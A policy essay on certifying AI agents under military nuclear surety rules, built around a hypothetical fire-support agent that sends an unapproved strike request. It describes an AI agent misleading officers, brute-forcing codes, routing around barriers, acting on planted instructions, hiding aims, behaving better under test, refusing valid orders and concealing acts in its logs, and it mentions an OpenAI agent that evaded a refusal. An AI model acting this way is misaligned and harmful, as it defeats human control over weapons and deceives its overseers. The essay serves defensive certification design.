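The Air Force does not allow nuclear software to modify its own instructions or those of any other application. An AI agent would seem to comply, because its weights normally stay fixed while it works, and a memory lock could ensure that they do.

But text also steers an agent, and that text changes constantly. When the depot's agent saves a note such as "skip the second check for this supplier" and reads it the next day, it has changed its own behavior without changing its weights. The manual's definition of software includes scripts, configuration files and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, which supports treating the note as software. On that reading, an agent that writes its own notes is modifying its own instructions, and a planted email would be software that no certifier had approved.

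Under the same reading, agents would also violate the rule that the weapon system run only trusted applications. The system must verify that each program is the approved one before running it, for example by checking a cryptographic signature. Many agents write short programs as they work and run them immediately. A depot could block these programs, but a signature check would not catch an instruction that reaches the model as ordinary text.

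The rules on human intent are easier to apply to an agent because they restrict how a command reaches the weapon, whatever the software's reasons. Before software can issue the final command to launch or release, a person must give two distinct confirmations that can't happen by accident, and one human action must be enough to cancel. The manual also warns against designs that ready a weapon automatically unless an operator intervenes. An agent that goes ahead after ten minutes unless an officer objects would have the same flaw.

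Language models have particular weaknesses in following the rules about codes. Software may repair a damaged code only with a fixed mathematical error-correction method, but a language model given a garbled code might fill in the missing characters with a plausible guess. Software must also overwrite authorization codes after sending them, but an agent usually keeps what it has read in its working text, and its operators want complete logs in case they have to investigate its conduct. The simplest way to both erase codes and keep complete logs is to keep codes out of the model's input altogether.

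The two confirmations protect against accidental input but not against deception. If an agent shows an officer a false report of an incoming attack, the officer may deliberately confirm twice because of it, and the software would still have fully complied with the rule on human intent.

### Meeting the rules by restricting what surrounds the model

The manual may be more accommodating than this suggests. The Department of the Air Force says that methods that execute the software are more likely to reveal abnormal behavior than analysis and inspection, "particularly in complex systems". A language model is a complex system that verifiers can run millions of times. The instruction for verifiers to examine software at source-code level is also a "should", whereas the rules the Air Force enforces most strictly say "shall". A program office that can't meet a requirement may apply for a deviation.

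Testing alone still can't provide the proof that a cross-check requires. A sabotaged model may behave perfectly until it encounters a particular phrase, and a model can behave better when it detects a test. The stronger version of the argument relies on the equipment around the model. If that equipment would stop a bad command whatever the model did, certifiers would not need to understand the model.

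The manual describes a safeguard for unreliable software, a small device placed between the main processor and the weapon function. The processor regularly sends the device a "keep alive" message, and if the messages stop for a set time, the device disables every critical function. Because the device has only this job, engineers can examine it thoroughly and need less proof that the complicated software is reliable.

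The device works well if the agent's computer crashes, but it does little if the agent is running normally and pursuing the wrong goal, because its computer will keep sending the messages. A certifier could fix this by letting only an authorized person produce the message, for instance by holding down a switch wired directly to the device. The agent could not keep the weapon function active by itself, although it might persuade the person to keep holding the switch.

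The most complete form of restriction is isolation, and the Air Force already has rules for it. Continuous delivery is acceptable for software outside the nuclear critical part under conditions that include these:

- The two kinds of software run on separate processors, or in memory areas that an operating system keeps strictly apart.
- Status information flows in one direction only, from the nuclear critical software outward, and the outside software can't request it.
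- The outside software can't decrypt Critical Signals.
- Automated regression tests run on every release, and an independent team reviews the release process.

An agent could meet these conditions without anyone reading its weights. It could monitor a weapon system's condition, predict which parts will fail and be updated every month. Verifiers would examine the ordinary hardware and software that form the boundary around it. The Safety Center could still order a new examination of the nuclear critical software if enough changes accumulated outside it.

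The Air Force seems to want roughly this kind of help. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*, it is looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. Such an agent could stay outside the nuclear critical part as long as none of its output reached software that handles Critical Signals.

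A model can meet the rules only if the nuclear critical software accepts no input from it. This rules out many jobs someone might want an agent to do, such as translating an order into commands for the weapon system. As a compromise, the agent could draft a command and a small, certified program could check it. The program could confirm the format and the officer's code, but it could not tell whether the officer had approved the command because of a misleading summary from the same agent.

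Isolation also doesn't stop people from acting on an agent's bad advice. The Air Force exempts the software that plans aircraft missions from nuclear safety certification because a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system, which counts as human intent. If an agent in the planning software proposed the wrong coordinates and an officer copied them, the protected signal would carry the wrong target to the weapon. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the coordinates with a source that the agent could not change.

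## Ways to structure certification when the categories overlap

An Air Force verification team can look for faults and sabotage in one study, but the nuclear program sorts hazards under four standards. An AI agent's unapproved act may fall under two of them or none, and which ones apply may depend on a cause that nobody can establish.

The officials who write the rules could respond in at least five ways, and the case of the battalion's fire-support agent is a useful test of each. The agent's unapproved request to shell a farmhouse might have come from a software fault, a misread order, a learned shortcut, a hidden aim or a planted instruction. Suppose for this comparison that the nuclear standards cover artillery, and that sending a request counts as a step toward releasing a weapon.

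### Apply all four standards to every act

The least disruptive change is to keep the four standards but stop asking which one applies. The program office lists every act by the agent that could bring a weapon closer to use, such as sending a request, filling in the approval field or editing a target's coordinates. For each act, the office has to show that all four standards hold, whatever caused the act.

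For sending a request, the standard on accidents requires little, because the agent never touches the shells and can't make one explode in a fire. The other standards take real work:

- Deliberate acts: an agent that tries to send an unapproved request must fail.
- Inadvertent acts: a bug or a misunderstanding must not send one.
- Unauthorized access or actions: an outsider must not be able to send one through the agent's account.

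The officer's private code, which the battery's equipment checks before accepting a request, does much to meet all three standards. The standard on inadvertent acts is still useful alongside the one on deliberate acts, even though a safeguard that stops a determined agent will usually stop a clumsy one. For example, the checking equipment might have a relay that sticks in the "accept" position after a power cut. An analyst working through a list of parts that might fail would find it, but one looking for clever attacks could easily miss it.

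The main drawback is repetition. If the agent can perform 12 such acts and each requires substantial work under three standards, the office has to make 36 findings. Retraining can change any part of the model's behavior, so the office has to repeat those findings for each new model. If the developer replaces the model four times a year, that makes 144 findings a year.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. It bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

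If the department adopted a similar rule for agents, the workload would depend on whether a new version of a model counts as a material change. It should count when a finding relies on the model's own conduct, but it need not when the finding relies only on the officer's code, because the battery will reject any request without the code, whichever version sends it.

This structure has two weaknesses. One test of the agent may supply the evidence for most of the findings, so a mistake in that test would undermine all of those findings. The structure also leaves gaps between the standards. When an OpenAI agent got around a refusal and copied files from the Australian Medicare portal, its conduct probably fitted none of the four, so an office that applied them all would still have had no objection.

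### Write rules about outcomes

An agency could instead write each requirement as an outcome that must not happen, without specifying the cause. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) moved security analysis in this direction by shifting its focus from threats to the system structure that lets them succeed. Leveson (2020) later proposed a single definition that covers both safety and security.

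The method that grew out of this work treats an accident as a loss of control and not only as a chain of broken parts. For the battalion, an analyst would work through it as follows:

1. Name the losses that nobody can accept. One is the shelling of people whom the commander has not chosen as a target.
2. Name the conditions that could lead to such a loss. One is that the battery holds a request that nobody approved and is ready to fire on it.
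3. Draw the control structure, which means who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The officer instructs the agent, the agent sends requests to the battery, and observers' reports reach the officer through the agent.
4. Take each order or message and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone may give it when it is dangerous, or fail to give it when it is necessary. It may come too early, too late or out of order. It may also stop too soon or go on too long.
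5. Ask how each unsafe message could come about, including on purpose.

The safety and security versions of the method differ only in the last step, where the security version includes deliberate acts. All five causes in the farmhouse case produce the same unsafe message at step 4, so they lead to the same requirement that the battery must not accept a request the officer has not released.

Step 4 also reveals dangers that the four standards don't cover. The agent may fail to send a request that the officer approved, which could leave troops under attack without help. A request may arrive after friendly soldiers have moved into the farmhouse, or the battery may keep firing after the officer cancels.

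The method also helps against misleading information, because the analyst has to ask what picture of the situation each person or program in the control structure is working from. If the agent wrongly reports that the farmhouse has no civilians in it, the officer may approve the strike in good faith. The danger is the same whether the agent lost an observer's message or an enemy sent it a false one.

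A Navy missile test shows why it can help to start from the outcome to be prevented. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. No part had failed and the pilot had made no mistake, so a list of only broken parts and human errors would have missed the danger. Starting from "no live missile may leave the aircraft" would have given an analyst a reason to ask what the software could fire.

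### What the Pentagon already calls a failure

The Department of Defense already uses language of this kind for autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or as a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy cyberattacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the department repeated this list from its previous directive, issued in 2012.

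The Department of Energy has borrowed a similar idea from NATO. Its definition of "system assurance" requires justified confidence that a system has no exploitable weaknesses, whether somebody put them there on purpose or by accident.

Under Directive 3000.09, the farmhouse strike would be an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend as a target. The gun crew aimed at the farmhouse on purpose, so the term fits only if the officer's intention is what counts. The software fault, the misread order and the planted instruction match causes on the department's list. The learned shortcut and the hidden aim do not, but the list is open-ended, and in both cases the agent failed to perform as the battalion intended.

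The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems, so an agent that only handles messages may fall outside it. The 2023 text may also be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September, and required yearly reviews.

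The Pentagon's software rules of September 2026 also apply regardless of a defect's cause. MeriTalk reports that developers must review AI-generated code for both subtle bugs and security weaknesses, much as they would review human-written code.

A rule about an outcome still needs a test, and the test depends on an assumption about what causes the outcome. Suppose the officer's code has four digits. A garbled message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it, but an agent that tries one code per second will find it in less than three hours unless the equipment limits the number of attempts. Equipment without that limit would do well when tested with garbled messages and fail when tested with such an agent, even though the requirement is the same.

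*SAFE and Secure*, a paper on hazard analysis, partly addresses this problem by describing an error's effect on a component separately from its cause, and by classifying an attacker's powers in the same scheme as ordinary faults. An analyst can then work out what the battery would do with a valid-looking request that nobody approved before considering who or what might produce one.

The outcome method is better supported by evidence in safety than in security. Its developers report that the safety version finds the accident scenarios that fault trees find, and many others in which no part breaks. When they introduced the security version, their only evidence for it was case studies. They accept that nobody can prove that a list of losses or scenarios is complete.

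### Assume that the agent is a hostile insider

An unauthorized launch analysis, which already looks for ways that a person could misuse a weapon, works for an agent too. The analyst assumes that the agent wants the farmhouse shelled, knows the battalion's procedures and will use everything its accounts allow. For the battalion, the search might run like this:

1. The agent types the officer's initials into the approval field. The battalion responds by requiring the officer's code.
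2. The agent tries codes until one works. The battalion sets the equipment to lock after three wrong codes.
3. The agent sends the request through another unit's channel, where the equipment doesn't check codes. The battalion removes its access to that channel.
4. The agent tells the officer that enemy troops are in the farmhouse, and she enters her code. The battalion arranges for observers' original reports to reach her by a route that the agent can't change.

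The analyst starts again after each repair. The certifier has to show that nothing the agent can do will make the guns fire without a properly informed human decision. A hostile agent could do anything with its accounts that a bug in the agent could, so the analysis covers all five causes. It doesn't cover faults in the barriers, such as the sticking relay, which need a separate study.

The method's main advantage is that the evidence it requires can be produced today. The certifier needs access lists, network diagrams and results from tests in which skilled people use the agent's accounts to attack the barriers. Nobody has to interpret the model's weights or determine what the agent intends.

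Assuming the worst of the agent also makes the analysis easier to update. Under its 1996 rules, the Department of Defense started such an analysis as soon as it had enough design data, covered every subsystem, and updated the analysis when it modified the weapon. An analyst who had assumed the worst would not need to repeat everything for a new model version, although a more capable version might manage an attack that the analyst had dismissed as too difficult. A new permission would always need to be analyzed.

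A launch analysis goes further than the testing and monitoring that Pistillo and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't depend on the model's record.

The weakness is that an agent may find a route the analyst didn't think of. Because of secrecy, the battalion's officers may also never see the analyst's report or learn why the agent lacks a certain permission, and one of them may restore the permission to save time.

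### Add a fifth standard

A fifth standard could require measures to prevent an AI agent from arming, launching or releasing a weapon on its own initiative. Its appeal is mostly administrative, because some office would have to take responsibility for the problem, fund a study of it and collect reports. It would also close the gap left by insider rules that refer only to persons.

The phrase "on its own initiative" is hard to apply to the farmhouse case because it clearly fits only the hidden aim. A learned shortcut may or may not count as initiative, and in the other three cases the request began with a bug, the officer's message or the enemy's text. The standard could instead cover any unapproved act by an agent, whatever prompted it. That wording would work, but it amounts to an outcome rule for one kind of actor, and an agency could put it in a manual without changing the standards.

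A new standard would also take time to adopt, judging by the slow adoption of the reworded fourth standard. The evidence for meeting a standard on the agent's own acts would be weak, because certifiers would return to testing the agent's tendencies, and such tests can't practically rule out rare misbehavior.

The fifth standard could also make it easy for people to shift blame to the agent. A unit that had given its agent far too much access could record the event as the agent's act and leave its own decision out of the report.

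Researchers have drawn on nuclear practice for many other AI rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and sorts them into four areas, of which domestic safety regulation is the closest to certification. She discusses a study relevant to the feasibility of "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on warheads. Such a lock would not need a fifth standard, because it would block an unapproved act under any of the four existing standards.

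### Keep agents off the path to the weapon

The strictest structure bars agents from every step between a human decision and the weapon's effect. Leveson argues for roughly this in nuclear command and control, the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. She would allow only the most rigorous development practices there, and she thinks this rules out "unassurable technologies like AI".

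She credits the safety record of nuclear bombs to simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Incompatibility means that the arming signal is so unlike anything in an accident that a fire or a short circuit won't produce it by chance. Software on the path removes that protection if it can generate the signal, because a software error could then send it correctly.

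In the farmhouse case, the agent could still read reports and suggest targets, but the duty officer would send each request herself over equipment the agent can't reach. The agent could not resend an old draft, fill in her initials or obey an enemy's instruction to transmit. The certifier would only have to show that the agent has no connection to that equipment, which is the easiest of the five tasks. Inspectors could check this by tracing the cables and trying to send a request from the agent's account.

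The barrier would have to be physical or at least built into the equipment. A written rule assigning the agent to other work would not be enough, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Deciding where the path begins is harder. If it begins when the officer decides, the agent can still mislead her beforehand. If it also includes the information she relies on, the agent can't summarize reports either, and the battalion loses most of the benefit of using it. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent supply only information that the officer can check against an independent source.

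Barring agents could make operations somewhat slower and less reliable. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, if well used, could convey leaders' orders quickly, carry out launch orders faithfully and give leaders more time in a crisis. But they mostly mean older programs that follow fixed rules, and a ban on AI agents could still allow those.

The Pentagon is moving in the other direction for conventional weapons. In April 2026, officials approved new targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The department has also announced a network of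 AI agents to give commanders faster access to information.

### Choosing among the five

| Structure | Who would make the case | Evidence available now | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four standards for every act | Program office, with separate analysts for accidents, misuse and security | Good for the equipment around the agent, poor for its conduct | Many repeated findings |
| Outcome rules | Engineers and operators together, with an independent reviewer | Control diagrams and tests of each barrier | Time to agree on the outcomes and scenarios |
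| Hostile insider | Independent analysts with access to secret details | Access lists, network diagrams and attack tests | Lost permissions, and secrecy about the reasons |
| Fifth standard | A new study group | Mostly behavior tests, which can't rule out rare acts | Years of rule-writing |
| No agents on the path | Network engineers and inspectors | Inspection of physical and digital connections | Slower work and less automation |

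An agency can combine these standards. It could write the requirement as an outcome, test it by assuming a hostile agent, and find that keeping the agent off the path is the easiest way to pass. That combination looks best for nuclear weapons, because one error would do enormous harm and the evidence that a connection is missing is much better than the evidence about how a model behaves. The choice is closer for the battalion, since a slow request can also lead to deaths. The fifth standard adds the least in either case.

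### Whether worst-case analysis would certify anything

An agent that can do useful work can usually do harm with the same permissions. A critic could therefore argue that an analyst who assumes the worst will always refuse to certify the agent, so the analysis adds work without changing the decision.

The nuclear program has planned for hostile insiders for decades and still fields weapons. In 1996 the Department of Defense accepted that it could not eliminate the chance of an unauthorized launch, and asked analysts to help reduce it as far as possible. The analyst certifies the whole arrangement, not the agent alone, so a battalion whose guns won't fire without the officer's code can pass even if its agent would fail a character test.

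The objection is much stronger when the harm comes through a person. No code protects the farmhouse if the officer enters it because the agent has misled her. Whether the analyst can approve such a job depends on whether she can check the agent's information with much less effort than producing it takes. She can compare a set of coordinates with an observer's original report in half a minute. She can't check a picture that the agent has assembled in five seconds from a hundred sensors, so the objection holds for that job, and worst-case analysis would certify nothing.

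For nuclear weapons, refusing to certify an agent is the right result. For artillery, commanders already accept advice from people who might be wrong or disloyal, and could reasonably accept some risk from an agent, provided they don't give every unit a copy with the same flaw.

A requirement that nobody can meet is also risky in practice because people will look for exemptions. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the special reviews of autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. If worst-case analysis rejected every agent, waivers could become routine, and agents would then enter service with less scrutiny than under a more modest standard.

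### Always and never

Strict limits can also stop legitimate use. People who study nuclear command call this conflict within nuclear surety the always/never dilemma, because weapons should always work when their use is authorized and never work otherwise. Extra safeguards usually help with "never" and hurt "always".

To illustrate the tradeoff between stopping unapproved requests and blocking valid ones, suppose the battalion handles 10,000 requests, one of which is unapproved. Each barrier independently stops 99 percent of unapproved requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of valid ones.

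| Barriers | Chance that the unapproved request gets through | Valid requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 199 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 297 |

The third barrier blocks another 98 valid requests to reduce a chance that was already 1 in 10,000. Troops waiting for help would probably not want a third barrier. A nuclear force might, because one unauthorized detonation would be much worse than one wrong artillery strike. But a valid nuclear order may come only once, and a 3 percent chance that the three barriers block it matters to anyone who relies on deterrence.

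The Department of Energy's concept of surety includes use control, which covers measures that "ensure timely authorized use" while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation. The department's evaluations must consider both deliberate misuse and denial of authorized use. Its staff must also check whether a control that helps one aspect of surety harms another. Certifiers could apply this rule to agents by measuring how many valid requests each new barrier blocks.

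Similarly, under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In his September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, ExecutiveGov reports. He also required a signed explanation for any request that officials reject. Pressure on the "always" side is therefore easy to find in current policy, although the memorandum concerns weapons whose errors do far less damage than a nuclear detonation.

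### When an agent refuses a valid order

Suppose the officer approves a strike on a bridge and enters her code, but the agent declines to send the request because one report mentions a clinic nearby. If the weapon were nuclear, would the refusal count as denial of authorized use?

The Department of Energy's definition covers an "unauthorized act", which can reasonably be read to include a refusal because the department counts errors of omission among unauthorized acts in its safety work. Whether the refusal is authorized then depends on whether anyone with authority approved the reason for it. If the commander had told the agent to hold any request near a clinic, the agent would be following orders. Directive 3000.09 even requires an autonomous weapon to stop or ask the operator when it can't complete an engagement as the commander intended.

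If the reluctance came from the developer's training and nobody in the chain of command had approved it, the refusal would be a denial of authorized use. Refusing an unlawful order is not such a denial, because the order isn't valid and proper authority couldn't approve it. The agent might still judge the law wrongly, just as it might misread the report about the clinic.

Current policy discourages refusals that come from outside the chain of command. According to the summary of NSPM-11 in Small Wars Journal (2026), military AI must be "steerable, and controllable", and government contracts must keep vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. It is unclear whether training a model, before delivery, to decline certain missions counts as degrading a system.

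The battalion can avoid most of the problem by keeping another way to send the request. If the officer can pick up a radio, the agent's refusal delays her by only a minute, and it may be a useful warning about the clinic. An agent with no place on the path can't block an order, so barring agents helps with "always" (authorized orders go through) as well as "never" (unauthorized ones don't).

But an agent can also block the use of a working missile from a distance, by falsely reporting that it is broken. A person would need a way to test the missile without relying on the agent.

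### Cause before the act and after it

Outcome rules can also hide information that people need to make repairs. Suppose the battery rejects a request that lacks the officer's code. Under the outcome rule, nothing went wrong, since the barrier held. But the battalion still needs to know why the agent sent the request, because different causes need very different repairs.

| Cause | First repair | What investigators can still rely on |
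|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Fix the program around the model and test it after a lost connection | Most of the agent's earlier work |
| Misread order | Replace typed approval with a button or a code | Most earlier work, after a check of similar messages |
| Learned shortcut | Change what training rewards, then test again | Only fields that the agent could not fill in itself |
| Hidden aim | Withdraw every copy of the model | Nothing that the agent wrote or could have changed |
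| Planted instruction | Remove the document and find out who else received it | Work from before the document arrived |

A fault needs debugging, and the agent's own logs may help, but investigators should distrust those logs if the agent is concealing something. If they mistake a hidden aim for a bug, they may take the agent's false reports as confirmation that they have fixed it.

This suggests that cause should not matter when a certifier decides which barriers to require before an act, but should matter when investigators decide what to repair afterward. The first half of this proposal is mostly right, because before the act there are only possible causes, and the barrier has to hold against all of them. The four-digit code shows the exception. A certifier has to decide how hard something might push against the barrier, and a search by a capable agent is a much harder test than random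 noise. The safe choice for anything near a weapon is to assume a search, but testing against random noise is enough for an agent that orders spare boots.

Certification can leave the question of cause to investigators only until the first incident, because what they learn about one agent can apply to every other copy of the model. If they find that an agent concealed an unapproved request, the other copies' certificates have to change before any of them acts.

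Investigators may also need weeks to find the cause, but the commander has to decide that night whether to keep using the agent. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 is a good reason to assume in the meantime that the agent acted deliberately, because OpenAI's repair was enough to fix a fault but not to stop agents that were looking for a way through.

To make a later investigation possible, certifiers could require a log that the agent can't edit, a stored copy of the exact model version, and a record of everything the agent read before they approve it for the battalion. They could also require the battalion to investigate rejected requests as well as successful ones. These measures don't prevent the first bad request, but they let investigators rerun the night of the farmhouse with one detail changed at a time, such as removing the enemy's document or having the officer reply promptly.

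Even then, they may be unable to tell a learned shortcut from a hidden aim. The cautious course is to treat the case as a hidden aim and withdraw the agent until better evidence appears. The battalion can safely withdraw it only if soldiers still know how to send a fire request by radio, so it has to keep them in practice.
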